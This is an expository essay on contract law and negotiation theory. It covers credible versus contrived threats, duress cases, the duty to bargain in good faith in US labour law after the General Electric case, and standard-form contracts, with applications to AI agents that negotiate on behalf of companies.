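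Estimating D_S is difficult too, since a seller often pays less than a court would award. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar imagine a court equally likely to award 500 or 1,500. The average award is 1,000, but a seller with only 1,100 in assets would pay either 500 or 1,100, an average of 800. Delays and low settlements reduce the figure further.

The buyer's desperation doesn't normally make the threat more credible, because it doesn't reduce what the seller would lose by breaching. But it can matter when the seller withholds delivery one day at a time, because each day adds little to what the seller owes while the buyer's losses may mount quickly. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that such a threat is credible.

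### Buying a credible threat

A seller without a credible threat may be able to create one. Suppose the seller whose cost is 115 posts a bond of 10 that it forfeits if it delivers at the old price of 100. Delivering would then lose it 25 instead of 15, while breaching would still lose it 20. Its threat to breach is now credible, although the machine costs no more to make than before.

This bond wouldn't earn the seller much. The seller forfeits nothing at any price above 100, so the buyer could offer 101 and the seller would accept. To hold out for 125, the seller would need a bond of 30 that it forfeits at any lower price. If it then sold at just under 125, it would earn almost 10 on the machine and lose the 30, which is slightly worse than a breach.

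Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recognize that sellers can manufacture credibility by inflating their own costs, taking on debts that other creditors can collect ahead of the buyer, or neglecting to line up a second supplier. They concede that the case for enforcing every credible threat is weaker where such tactics are a serious problem. Courts could refuse to enforce deals that depend on these tactics, if they can detect them. The parties could also agree from the start that the price will follow the seller's costs, though this shifts risk to the buyer.

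They also argue that manipulation is often expensive, because the seller has to push its cost above the price by more than D_S. This is less reassuring when the seller can use a bond, because a seller whose bond works gets all of it back, while inflating costs wastes money even when the tactic works. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a bond that punishes a seller for keeping its contract, and a court or counterpart that can read the bond's terms would find this manipulation much easier to detect than the neglect of a supplier.

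### What would have happened without the threat

Elhauge would treat the seller with the bond the same as the seller without it. He compares three outcomes for the party making the threat: keeping the contract as it is (C_t), getting the changes it demands (M_t), and carrying out the threat (T_t). That party always prefers M_t, or it wouldn't demand the changes. If M_t > T_t > C_t, it would rather carry out the threat than keep the contract, so the threat is an uncontrived warning. If M_t > C_t > T_t, it would have kept the contract if it couldn't make threats, so the threat is contrived.

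The machine example, with a demand for 120, gives these results for the seller:

| Seller's situation | Delivers at 100 | Breaks the contract | Delivers at 120 | Credible? | Contrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 130 | −30 | −20 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Cost of 115, no bond | −15 | −20 | +5 | No | Yes |
| Cost of 115, bond of 10 | −25 | −20 | +5 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the seller would now rather break the contract than keep it. But a seller that couldn't make threats would never have posted the bond, so the correct figure for C_t is −15, as in the row above. Elhauge makes the same point about debts, costs and formal commitments that a party takes on to support a threat.

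If courts stop a seller from profiting from an uncontrived warning, the seller breaks the contract, and both sides end up worse off than under the new deal. But if the threat was contrived, the seller responds to the same restriction by keeping the contract, as the buyer wanted.

The seller loses a chance to extract money in that case, but Elhauge argues that before signing, it too should want courts to ban contrived threats. A buyer that expects the seller to extract more money later will pay less at the outset, or spend less on preparations that depend on the contract. And if a change would benefit the seller by more than it hurts the buyer, the seller can get it without a threat by paying a bonus B, where M_t − C_t > B > C_r − M_r. The subscript r marks the same outcomes for the recipient of the threat, here the buyer.

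Some contrived threats also fail. If the buyer wrongly thinks the seller is bluffing, the seller carries out the threat and both lose. In the example with a cost of 115, a breach would destroy a gain of 35, the difference between the machine's value and its cost. If the buyer rightly thinks the seller is bluffing, the dispute still wastes time.

The argument is convincing when buyers foresee the threats. A seller that deals with naive buyers may do better if courts allow contrived threats, because those buyers won't ask for a lower price up front. The ban therefore doesn't benefit every seller, though that is hardly a reason to allow such threats.

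Contrived threats can be credible even without a bond. For example, a seller may withhold delivery day by day, accepting a small loss each day because it expects the buyer to give in soon. A party may also carry out one threat so that others will believe the next. Elhauge thinks the credibility test becomes circular in this second case. Such threats are credible if courts enforce the resulting deals, because a reputation for carrying out threats is then profitable. If courts don't enforce the deals, the reputation is worthless and the threats aren't credible. The test therefore supports whichever rule the courts follow.

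In a later paper, *Credible Coercion*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) accept that undoing a deal can help the victim if the threat wasn't credible, or if people can be deterred from making threats at all. Elhauge's argument depends on the second possibility. A seller that hasn't yet posted its bond can still decide not to if it knows the bond won't be profitable. Once it has posted the bond, a refusal only leads to the breach. The two positions therefore differ mainly on whether people who make threats consider how others will respond.

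Elhauge's test is hard to apply because it requires proof of what would have happened without the threat, which nobody can observe. Bayern (2015) raises this difficulty in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress* about a similar test by Mark Seidenfeld and Murat Mungan, under which a threat is improper if its only purpose is to extract value. Suppose a homeowner threatens to plant trees that would spoil a neighbour's view, and the neighbour pays to prevent it. A court would have to decide whether the homeowner really likes trees. Bayern adds that such a test rewards people for developing tastes that justify their threats, since a homeowner who comes to love trees can collect the money.

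The same objection applies to AI agents. A company could choose a model that tends to walk away from any request for a discount, long before it has a particular customer in mind. Elhauge would presumably call the model's refusals contrived if the company chose it for this tendency. The customer would have trouble proving that motive. Anyone with access to the model could test whether it behaves differently in negotiations where it can't make threats, but this wouldn't reveal why the company chose it.

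### Three disputed cases

In *Alaska Packers v Domenico* (1902), fishermen signed on in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus 2 cents for every salmon they caught. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the fixed pay to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and couldn't get replacements before the short season ended, so it agreed. The trial court upheld the new deal, reasoning that the company must have preferred it to suing the men, but the federal appeals court refused to enforce it.

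The fishermen said that their nets were defective, but the trial court found that the nets were sound. On that finding, Elhauge considers the threat clearly contrived. By leaving, each man would have given up his season's pay, paid his own way back to San Francisco and risked a claim for damages. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that on the standard account the threat wasn't credible either, so both tests support the appeals court. However, they have argued elsewhere that the men would have left, in which case their test would support the trial court. Elhauge replies that the case shows how the law treats the facts as the court found them, whatever actually happened. If the nets were defective, the men would have caught fewer fish and earned less by staying, which makes it more likely that they would have left.

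Elhauge also considers what would have happened if another firm in Alaska had offered the men $90. Assuming they were too poor to pay damages, they would have left even if they couldn't ask for more, so he would treat their demand for $100 as an uncontrived warning. This seems too generous by his own standards, because he says elsewhere that a demand is contrived to the extent that it exceeds what the party needs to perform, and slightly more than $90 would have kept the men at work. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar are warier of threats that depend on a better offer, because a party that takes the offer can use the money to pay damages.

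In *Austin v Loral* (1971), Austin supplied gear parts to Loral, which made radar sets for the US Navy. When Loral won a second Navy contract, it told Austin that it would order only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin objected, and the next day it threatened to stop deliveries under the first contract unless Loral ordered all the parts for the second from Austin and paid more for those under the first, even the ones already delivered. Austin stopped deliveries, and Loral gave in. Loral later sued to recover the increases and won, because Loral couldn't have got the parts elsewhere and damages wouldn't have made up for the delay.

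Neither the majority nor the dissenting judges considered whether Austin's threat was credible. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think it might have been. Austin said its costs had risen, and it stopped delivering. But it was solvent and could perhaps have afforded full damages, in which case breaching might have cost it more than delivering.

Elhauge finds it easier to decide that the threat was contrived. A supplier that loses money on each part doesn't usually insist on making more of them, and rising costs can't explain a higher price for parts it has already delivered. Bayern discusses one possible answer, a variation by Seidenfeld and Mungan in which the larger order lets Austin buy better equipment and make each part more cheaply. That could explain why Austin wanted the extra work, but not the back payments. Elhauge's reading therefore seems better. The stoppage shows that Austin was prepared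 to carry out its threat after making it, but not that Austin would have stopped deliveries if there had been no second order to fight over.

Bayern worries more broadly that if a supplier can demand a new price whenever breaking the contract would pay better than keeping it, the contract protects the buyer least when prices move against the supplier, which is often when the buyer needs it most. The criticism applies to both tests, since both would enforce the higher price for the machine when the seller's cost is 130. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would answer that the problem is weak remedies. Cancelling the new price doesn't give the buyer the old one, because the seller won't deliver at that price. Still, Bayern is right that the original contract may have been meant to put the risk of rising costs on the supplier, and a court that looks only at the supplier's incentives could miss this.

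In *Wolf v Marlton* (1959), a couple threatened to carry out a contract rather than break it. They had agreed to buy a house in a new development but then decided to divorce. They told the builder that unless it released them and returned their deposit, they would complete the purchase and resell the house to an "undesirable" buyer, which would lower the value of the builder's neighbouring land. The New Jersey court accepted that owners may sell to whomever they like, but held that the threat was wrongful if the couple had made it out of malice and only to injure the builder's business.

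This fits Elhauge's test well. Sellers normally want the highest bid, and looking only for buyers the builder would dislike would probably have lowered the price. The couple might have sold to such a buyer by chance, but they were threatening to make sure of it. If they had truthfully said that two bidders were left and that the one the builder feared had an even chance of winning, Elhauge would have called it an uncontrived warning.

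Under the credibility test, the result would depend on how bitter the couple were. If they were angry enough to accept a lower price just to hurt the builder, their threat was credible and the release should stand. Elhauge thinks courts are right to demand a more objective reason. People can fake anger, and they may work themselves into a real rage because it makes their threats more effective. He admits this rule will sometimes penalize a sincere warning.

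### Adding a moral baseline

Elhauge's test depends on a prediction about what would have happened, to which philosophers often add a moral standard. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the "expected" course of events, which for him included both what would probably happen and what morality requires. In one of his examples, an owner who beats his slave every day offers to skip a beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick calls it a threat because, when the two standards conflict, he uses the one that the recipient would prefer.

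Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* also combines prediction with morality, but gives morality more weight. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they have a right to be. The buyer of the machine has a right to delivery at 100, so on this view a demand for 120 is a threat whatever the seller's costs. Nozick's approach gives the same answer if morality requires the seller to keep its promise.

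A draft of Elhauge's article, *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2015), discusses these views at greater length. He objects that the moral standard can make matters worse. If the seller's cost is 130 and the court cancels the new price on moral grounds, the seller will break its promise altogether. Anyone who thinks this is wrong should want a heavier penalty for breaking contracts, which would raise D_S.

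That is a good argument about which deals to enforce, but it is less persuasive as an account of coercion. The slave owner would have carried out the beating anyway, yet few people would call his proposal a harmless warning. Elhauge avoids this result by limiting his test to otherwise lawful acts. An agent that uses the test should keep the same limit, so if someone threatens to publish stolen data, it doesn't matter whether they would have published it anyway.

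Whether a demand counts as a threat also depends on the moment chosen for comparison. In places, Nozick and Wertheimer look at what the recipient expected before hearing the threat. Nearly every buyer expects delivery, so this test would make nearly every demand for a higher price a threat. Schelling looked instead at what the speaker, just before speaking, would have wanted to do. A seller that had already posted its bond would by then prefer a breach, so Schelling would call its announcement a warning. Elhauge uses the moment before the seller posted the bond.

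### Refusing to sell for less

In each of these cases, an existing contract helps to show what would have happened without the threat. A company that asks a stranger for a price has no such contract. In the draft, Elhauge uses the market price instead. A seller's refusal to go below that price is an uncontrived warning, because a seller that couldn't bargain with this customer would sell to another one at the market price.

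Elhauge applies this even to desperate customers. In *Batsakis v Demotsis* (1949), a woman in wartime Greece had borrowed 500,000 drachmae, worth about $25, and promised to pay back $2,000 after the war. A Texas court enforced the promise. Elhauge defends the decision because lending was very risky, nobody had shown that other lenders charged less, and the lender would probably have refused without an enforceable promise. But this defence depends on the market rate, which nobody seems to have established.

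Elhauge also extends the argument to monopolists, since they too would rather sell to someone else at their usual price. This works for a seller with limited stock, but less well for an AI translation service with spare capacity, which can serve one more customer without turning anyone away. Protecting its posted price would still be a genuine reason for the service to refuse a discount, but if it could keep the discount secret, its refusal would look more like a bargaining tactic.

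The test gives clearer answers when something has cut the buyer off from the market. If the seller caused this, a demand for more than the market price is contrived. That rule would help the company that turned away a rival because of the provider's false assurance. If the market price was 47, Elhauge would let the company escape a contract at 49, although English courts probably wouldn't.

Bad luck can also leave a buyer with no other seller to turn to. Elhauge imagines an emergency room doctor refusing to treat Bill Gates for less than $1 billion. The doctor would normally treat him at the usual rate, so the threat is contrived.

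A seller can face a similar problem. In 1849, three whaling ships came across another whaler stuck on rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and bought its oil at auction for very little. There was more oil than they could carry, so they had no reason to bid against each other. In *Post v Jones* (1856), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The ordinary salvage payment would have made the rescue highly profitable, so the ships would have taken the oil without the bargain price. Elhauge would decide differently if the rescuers had spent money searching for ships in trouble and the ordinary payment didn't cover that cost, because without a higher payment they wouldn't have been there.

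A seller can also threaten to use an unrelated power over the buyer. Suppose the translation provider also hosts the company's website and threatens to stop hosting it unless the company buys translations at 48. If the hosting is profitable and the provider has no other reason to stop, the threat is contrived, even if the hosting contract allows the provider to stop at any time. An agent should therefore check whether its principal would lose anything besides the proposed deal by refusing.

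None of this helps when the two sides are dividing a surplus that neither could get elsewhere. If the translation provider refuses to sell for less than 48, the refusal looks contrived, because the provider would accept any price above its cost of 40 if it couldn't insist on more. The company's refusal to pay more than 42 would look contrived too, because it would accept any price below 50 if it couldn't insist on less. Elhauge concludes that his test gives neither side a special right to cancel and that courts should enforce whatever price the two sides agree on.

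Seidenfeld and Mungan reach a similar result by exempting plain refusals to deal from their test. Bayern explains that without this exemption, a customer who guessed that a dealer would sell a car for as little as $25,000 could force a sale by offering that amount. But he finds the exemption arbitrary, because refusing a profitable sale just to get more money is the kind of behaviour they otherwise condemn under their test.

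Suppose, finally, that the provider locked its instructions at 48 only because it expected the company's agent to give in. By Elhauge's reasoning about commitments, the lock is contrived. Without it, though, the two sides would bargain between 40 and 50, and his test doesn't show whether they would have settled on 45, on 48 anyway, or on some other price. The credibility test also favours keeping the deal, because the provider really would refuse anything lower and the company gains 2 by accepting. An agent might still turn down such providers to discourage the tactic, but once it has accepted 48, neither test gives it a reason to go back on the deal.

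## When refusing to negotiate is itself unlawful

Duress and the tests for contrived threats apply to bargains that people have already struck. In ordinary commerce, the law almost never requires a seller like the translation provider to discuss its price beforehand. The seller may name one figure, decline to explain it and end the conversation.

### The freedom to walk away

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Mr and Mrs Miles owned a photographic processing business in London. In March 1987 they agreed in principle to sell it to the Walford brothers for £2 million. Mr Miles also promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the brothers' bank confirmed by that Friday that it would lend the money. The bank did so, but at the end of the month the couple announced that they would sell to a company linked to their auditors, which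 had raised its offer from £1.9 million to £2 million.

The Walfords thought the business was worth about £3 million and sued for the difference. They argued that Mr Miles's promise implied a duty to go on negotiating with them in good faith for as long as he wanted to sell. Lord Ackner, speaking for all five judges, held that the law recognises no such duty. Negotiators may leave, or threaten to, in the hope of a better offer, and a court cannot decide which reasons for leaving are proper. He called a duty of good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". The Walfords kept only the £700 that the trial judge had awarded for misrepresentation, to cover their wasted expenses.

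Lord Ackner accepted that a seller can make a binding promise, in return for something, not to deal with anyone else for a fixed period. Mr Miles's promise failed because it had no end date. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bingham would have enforced it for a reasonable time and would not have let the sellers cut that time short with a "bogus impasse". Lord Ackner replied that this would indirectly bring back the duty to negotiate. A buyer's agent that wants exclusivity in England should therefore ask for an end date.

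French law also leaves parties free to open, conduct and break off negotiations, but Article 1112 of the Civil Code requires them to act in good faith throughout. In the *Manoukian* case of 2003, France's highest civil court upheld damages against shareholders who had promised their shares to one buyer and let another go on negotiating for two more weeks. The court refused to compensate the disappointed buyer for the profits it had hoped to make from the deal, and Article 1112 now rules out such compensation too. The shareholders' wrong was leading the buyer on, which a French provider does not do if it announces at the outset that 48 is final and means it.

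Parties can sometimes create a duty to negotiate by contract. In *Southernport Developments (Pty) Ltd v Transnet Ltd* (2004), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that an agreement to negotiate in good faith was certain enough to enforce when an arbitrator would settle any dispute. The arbitrator removed the uncertainty that had troubled Lord Ackner.

### General Electric's "firm, fair offer"

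US labour law is the main exception to the freedom to refuse to negotiate. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain with each other. Under section 8(d), they must meet at reasonable times and "confer in good faith", but the duty doesn't "require the making of a concession". A party can therefore lawfully refuse every demand, as long as it meets and bargains in good faith. The National Labor Relations Board decides whether a party has met this duty, and federal appeals courts review its decisions.

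The hardest test of this rule was the Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969). A 1946 strike had forced General Electric (GE) into a settlement that it later called a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice-president, then proposed selling pay offers to workers the way GE sold appliances to customers. GE asked local managers what their staff wanted, estimated the cost of the options, and put together one complete offer, holding nothing back for later bargaining. It advertised the offer heavily. It would change the offer if the union pointed out facts it had missed, but not because the union disagreed or called a strike. Critics called the method Boulwarism.

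GE also made substantially the same offer to every union and told unrepresented workers that they would gain nothing by joining one. Raising its offer to one union would therefore have meant paying everyone more, much as a seller with a posted price can't easily give one customer a discount.

Traditional haggling often starts from demands that neither side takes seriously and ends on the terms both expected. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, suggested that GE's method could reach the same results more efficiently.

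When talks opened in 1960, the electrical workers' union IUE represented about 70,000 of GE's roughly 250,000 employees. GE's chief negotiator, Philip Moore, called the union's demands "astronomical". The union refused to rank them and described them all as "musts". When GE revealed its offer on 29 August, union negotiators asked it to delay the publicity so that they could suggest changes before GE's position became fixed. GE held most of the publicity back for one day. Over the next two months, a typical worker at some of the larger plants received more than 100 written messages from the company.

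The union repeatedly asked what the proposals would cost, so that it could rearrange the package within GE's budget. GE routinely answered that it talked about the "level of benefits", not costs. Asked what share of workers one plan would have helped, Moore said, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent."

On 28 September, a few days before the old contract expired, a union negotiator suggested moving some of the money GE had set aside for wages and income support into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost. Moore answered that GE had told employees "this is it" and "would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". GE had staked its reputation on not changing its offer, one of the commitments Schelling had described four years earlier. The union went on strike on 2 October and gave in three weeks later, before it had seen the full wording of the contract.

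### What the Board and the court condemned

In *General Electric Co* (1964), a majority of the NLRB held that a party with a take-it-or-leave-it attitude violates its duty to bargain even if it attends every meeting and sincerely wants to sign an agreement. The majority found that GE had reduced the union from a partner in the negotiations to an adviser, and had knowingly put itself in a position where it couldn't freely consider the union's proposals.

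The appeals court upheld this decision by two votes to one. It found that GE had broken the law by withholding information, offering separate deals to the union's local branches during the strike, and presenting an accident insurance plan that the union could accept or reject but not discuss. It also found that GE's conduct as a whole showed bad faith. Judge Kaufman wrote that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with "a widely publicized stance of unbending firmness" to the point where it can no longer change its position.

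Of the decisions discussed here, this one comes closest to a ruling on deliberate public precommitment. The duress cases didn't depend on whether the stronger party had made itself unable to concede. Kaufman treated knowingly doing that as equivalent to going through the motions of bargaining. He added that an employer who tells a negotiator not to budge and then leaves on a long vacation is no different from one who stays and repeats the order daily. On that reasoning, an employer couldn't escape the duty to bargain by giving an AI agent a fixed figure and then making itself unreachable.

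Kaufman also said that employers could still lawfully talk to their workers during negotiations and open with their best offer, and that they didn't have to haggle or make even minor concessions. The NLRB's guidance for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, similarly permits employers to bargain hard if they are seeking agreement in good faith.

### The offer, the publicity or the silence

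GE's clearest violation was withholding the cost figures. Even Judge Friendly, who dissented on GE's overall conduct, agreed that this was unlawful. The Supreme Court had already held in *NLRB v. Truitt* (1956) that an employer claiming it can't afford a raise must offer some proof. But withholding the figures was a separate violation, so it doesn't explain the wider finding against GE. If GE had handed over every cost study and still campaigned on its refusal to change its offer, it would apparently still have broken Kaufman's rule.

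The fixed offer alone wasn't enough to show bad faith. Judge Waterman, who voted with Kaufman, wrote that GE's refusal to yield and its lack of major concessions showed only that it had made a firm offer and stood by it. Board Member Jenkins had voted against GE but rejected any suggestion that fixing a position in advance is bad faith, since unions do the same when they demand standard terms from every employer in an area. Kaufman was less clear, because he quoted an earlier opinion condemning a "predetermined resolve not to budge". That is hard to reconcile with section 8(d), which doesn't require concessions. If a party never has to concede, it should be free to decide beforehand that it won't, as long as it still listens.

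Waterman considered the publicity the real fault. He thought that advertising firmness as a policy traps a company, because its pride and its reputation for truthfulness then depend on not changing its offer, and that it leads workers to think their union is useless. He would have let GE advertise its terms, call them fair and say that it saw no reason to change them at present. A GE spokesman came close to this during the 1969 talks. When asked whether the company's offer was final, he said, "Not necessarily, but it is all that should be there at this time."

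Friendly denied that GE had left itself unable to change its offer. It had added an option to reopen wage talks in 1962, offered more holiday in exchange for a smaller raise, and changed an insurance rule that workers disliked. The majority thought these changes too minor to count. Friendly also pointed out that a union which wins a good contract from one employer, and announces that it will take no less from others, is just as committed to its position as GE was, and nobody had thought that illegal. Section 8(c) of the Act protects employers' right to make arguments to their workers that contain no threats or promises, and in his view GE had mainly argued that a strike alone would win nothing more.

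Late in the strike, when the union was about to surrender, GE agreed to let local branches decide on a retraining scheme that it had previously refused to drop from its offer. This concession supports both sides. It suggests that fear of appearing to give in had held GE back, as the majority believed, but it also shows that GE could still change its offer once nobody would mistake the change for a defeat. The publicity had made retreat harder but not impossible, so Kaufman's claim that GE was "unable" to change its position was too strong.

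The same messages also attacked the union's standing with its own members, so the case is an imperfect precedent on precommitment. Kaufman's vacation example suggests that he would also have condemned GE for binding itself more quietly, but he didn't have to decide that. Waterman might well have disagreed.

The Second Circuit's *N.L.R.B. v. Pratt & Whitney Air Craft Div., United Technologies Corp* (1986) describes a later dispute in which the Board found that an aircraft engine maker had broken the law by withholding the results of an employee survey from the union. The Board rejected the charges that the company had bypassed the union or only pretended to bargain.

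### A duty to bargain without a duty to agree

Four months after the GE decision, the U.S. Supreme Court limited what the Board can do about bad faith in *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970). The steelworkers' union at a plant in Danville, Virginia, wanted the company to deduct union dues from wages. The company already made deductions for insurance and charities, and collected union dues at some of its other plants. It refused at Danville because it was "not going to aid and comfort the union". The Board found that the company's only aim was to prevent any agreement, and eventually ordered it to accept a dues-deduction clause, the first time in the Act's 35 years that the Board had imposed a term on either side.

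The Supreme Court overturned the order but let the finding of bad faith stand. Justice Black wrote that the Board supervises the process of bargaining and leaves the result to the parties' bargaining strength. Justice Douglas, one of two dissenters, would have allowed such an order only when a refusal had neither a business reason nor a bargaining purpose, so his exception would not cover a party holding out for a better price.

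GE therefore had to remain able to change its offer, but nobody could force it to. Because it had bargained in bad faith, GE had to take back strikers it had replaced at a plant in Georgia. But the court's decision came nine years after the strike, and Friendly complained that GE still couldn't tell what the Board's order to bargain in good faith prohibited. The Board's guidance also lets an employer put its last offer into effect once talks reach a genuine deadlock, so an employer that holds firm may still get its own terms.

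The duty comes from a statute that Congress passed to reduce industrial conflict, and it depends on a relationship that most automated deals lack. A certified union has the exclusive right to speak for its members, and neither side can simply find another counterpart for the next deal. GE and the IUE, for example, negotiated again in 1963, 1966 and 1969. The company buying translations can go elsewhere or do without, and the provider doesn't have to share its cost figures or listen to the company's arguments. The provider may even advertise that its instructions are locked, as long as that is true.

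A company that expects to buy from the same provider for years could write some of this protection into its contract. Under English law a bare promise to negotiate is unenforceable, so the contract would need duties that a court can check, such as disclosing costs before a price rise and sending any dispute over the new price to an arbitrator.

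## Standard terms that cannot be negotiated

A company can write such duties into its contract only if the provider will change the contract, and most providers won't. They use standard terms, which one side drafts in advance for many contracts and doesn't negotiate. Airlines, insurers, phone companies and software makers all use them, so most take-it-or-leave-it offers people receive are standard terms. Lawyers call the result a contract of adhesion, because the customer can only adhere to what the other side wrote.

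Courts enforce most standard terms, including many that customers would dislike if they knew about them. But they refuse to enforce some grossly one-sided terms, mainly where the customer was unlikely to notice them. Courts developed both practices for customers who don't read contracts, so an AI agent that reads every clause raises new questions.

### Why companies won't change the form

*Contracts of Adhesion* (Kessler, 1943) is the classic warning about such contracts. Kessler argued that freedom of contract made sense for parties of roughly equal strength who could bargain with each other, but that large companies were using it to dictate terms. A customer who disliked a clause often couldn't shop around, either because the company had a monopoly or because all its competitors used the same clause. Kessler feared that powerful companies could come to govern their customers much as feudal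 lords had governed their vassals. He also accepted that standard forms cut costs and that customers might share in the savings.

The point about competitors matters most for a buyer's agent. If one translation provider reserves the right to reuse its clients' texts, the company can go to another, but having many providers to choose from doesn't help if they all include the same clause.

*Contracts of Adhesion* (Rakoff 1995, first published in 1983) attributes fixed terms to the way companies are organized. Companies use standard forms partly to make their dealings with the market predictable, and partly because they are hierarchies with separate departments. One department drafts the contract and another sells. Sales staff may have some say over the price or delivery date, but head office gives them no authority over the other clauses. If they had it, head office would have to read every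 contract to find out what the company had promised, and staff who wanted to close a sale could give away the company's legal protections. So a salesperson who says "I can't change that" is usually telling the truth.

Most legal scholars think this arrangement is good overall. *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (1995) found "remarkable agreement" on this among American academics. Standard forms save the cost of bargaining and, more importantly, let a bureaucratic organisation decide centrally what it owes its customers.

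The saving from standard terms can easily exceed the value of a better clause. Suppose the translation provider's form limits its liability for mistakes. The company would pay 3 to remove the limit, and the extra risk would cost the provider 1, so removing it would add 2 to the surplus. But if a lawyer spends an hour rewriting the clause at a cost of 20, the change loses more than the whole deal is worth. The provider is better off refusing all such requests, and customers as a group may be too, since they would otherwise pay for the lawyers.

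AI weakens this argument. If a provider's software can assess and price a change to a clause for almost nothing, the gain of 2 is worth having, and refusing to discuss the clause looks more like a choice than a necessity. The provider might still want identical contracts to predict its liabilities, but software can also track exceptions.

### A commitment aimed at no one in particular

A standard form binds the company that uses it much as Schelling's absent board of directors binds the house buyer. The customer deals with sales staff who can't change the form, and anyone who can is hard to reach and has good reasons not to make exceptions.

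The company adopted its form for its customers in general, though, so of the four situations that could explain a demand for 48, the form is closest to the posted price. An agent known for refusing would get the same form as everyone else, so its principal would lose deals without getting better terms.

Some standard forms can still take advantage of customers. A phone company that reserves the right to raise prices halfway through a contract is predicting that hardly any customers will leave because of the clause. The company would change the form if enough customers refused it, but not for one refusal. Economists who defend standard terms rely on this effect in the informed-minority hypothesis, which holds that sellers in a competitive market have to offer everyone decent terms as long as some buyers read the terms and leave when they are bad.

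The share of customers who must leave to make a clause unprofitable depends on how much the clause is worth to the seller. Let m be the seller's profit on each sale without the clause, s the extra profit per sale that the clause brings, and r the share of customers who would leave because of it. The clause raises the seller's total profit if (1 − r)(m + s) > m, or equivalently if r < s/(m + s). If m is $20 and s is $2, the seller gains from the clause unless at least one customer in eleven leaves.

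### How few people read

Far fewer shoppers than that read the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. If a bad clause drove away two in every 1,000 buyers, a seller making $20 a sale would lose money on the clause only if it was worth less than about 4 cents a sale.

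*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used similar data and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. It also found that the people who did read it were as likely to buy the software whatever its terms. The second finding is worse for the informed-minority hypothesis, since readers who buy anyway put no pressure on the seller.

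Both studies covered software, which is fairly cheap and has little at stake in most clauses, and they measured only whether shoppers read the terms themselves. A journalist or consumer group can read a contract once and warn thousands of people, so sellers may lose more customers over bad terms than these figures imply, though only when the clauses attract attention.

Consumers can reasonably skip reading standard terms. Macneil (1984) observed that they usually know roughly what they are buying and what it costs, but not most of the other terms, and that nobody could honestly say they should read such long documents. Bakos and colleagues likewise concluded that finding the terms takes little effort and that the real obstacle is reading and understanding them.

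Competition therefore works much better on the price, which everybody sees, than on the clauses. In *The Law and Sociology*, a later commentary, Rakoff recalled that he had objected to the "invisible" terms, the many terms that the market doesn't discipline. His 1983 essay proposed that courts presume these terms unenforceable and apply the ordinary rules of contract law instead, but courts haven't gone that far.

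### What courts will strike out

American courts start by treating a signature or a click as agreement to the whole document. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn justified this by arguing that a customer specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed and gives "blanket assent" to the rest, provided the rest are not unreasonable and don't undercut the discussed terms. Hillman and Rachlinski (2002) argued that this theory also works for online contracts, even though the internet may give companies more chances to exploit consumers. Under their approach, courts would combine it with two older safeguards that protect customers' reasonable expectations and guard against unconscionable terms.

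Unconscionability is the doctrine by which courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Procedural unconscionability is unfairness in how the parties reached agreement, which can consist of surprise, such as a clause buried in small print, or the lack of any real choice. Substantive unconscionability is unfairness in the terms themselves. Most courts require some of each, and many accept less of one when there is more of the other.

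*Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965) shows how a court can consider the two together. A Washington store sold household goods on credit under a form that spread each payment across everything the customer still owed for, so Ora Lee Williams would own nothing outright until she had paid for everything. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take back goods she had been paying for since 1957. The federal appeals court told the trial court to consider whether she had lacked a meaningful choice and whether the terms unreasonably favoured the store. The form's obscure wording was relevant to the first question, and the loss of goods she had nearly paid for was relevant to the second.

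In rare cases, judges have found a price unconscionable. In *Jones v Star Credit* (1969), a New York court ruled that a couple on welfare did not have to pay any more for a freezer that was priced at $900 before credit charges but worth at most $300. A seller asking 48 for something worth 50 to the buyer would not face such a ruling.

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC) makes a similar distinction. It covers only contracts between businesses and consumers, and only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still binds both parties if it can work without that term.

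The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply this test in *Aziz* (2013), a dispute about a Spanish mortgage. To find an imbalance, a national court compares the consumer's position under the term with what it would be under national law if the contract didn't address the matter. To judge good faith, the court asks whether a seller dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably expect that the consumer would have agreed to the term if they had negotiated it individually.

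A court may not imagine the parties bargaining over the price. Article 4(2) of the Directive exempts the main subject matter of the contract and the adequacy of the price, as long as the contract states them in plain, intelligible language. In *Office of Fair Trading v Abbey National* (2009), when the UK was still in the EU, the consumer regulator wanted to assess bank charges for unauthorised overdrafts. The UK Supreme Court held that these charges were part of the price customers paid for their accounts as a whole, so the regulator couldn't challenge them as too high for what customers got in return. The Directive lets countries protect consumers more strictly, so the exemption doesn't apply everywhere in the EU.

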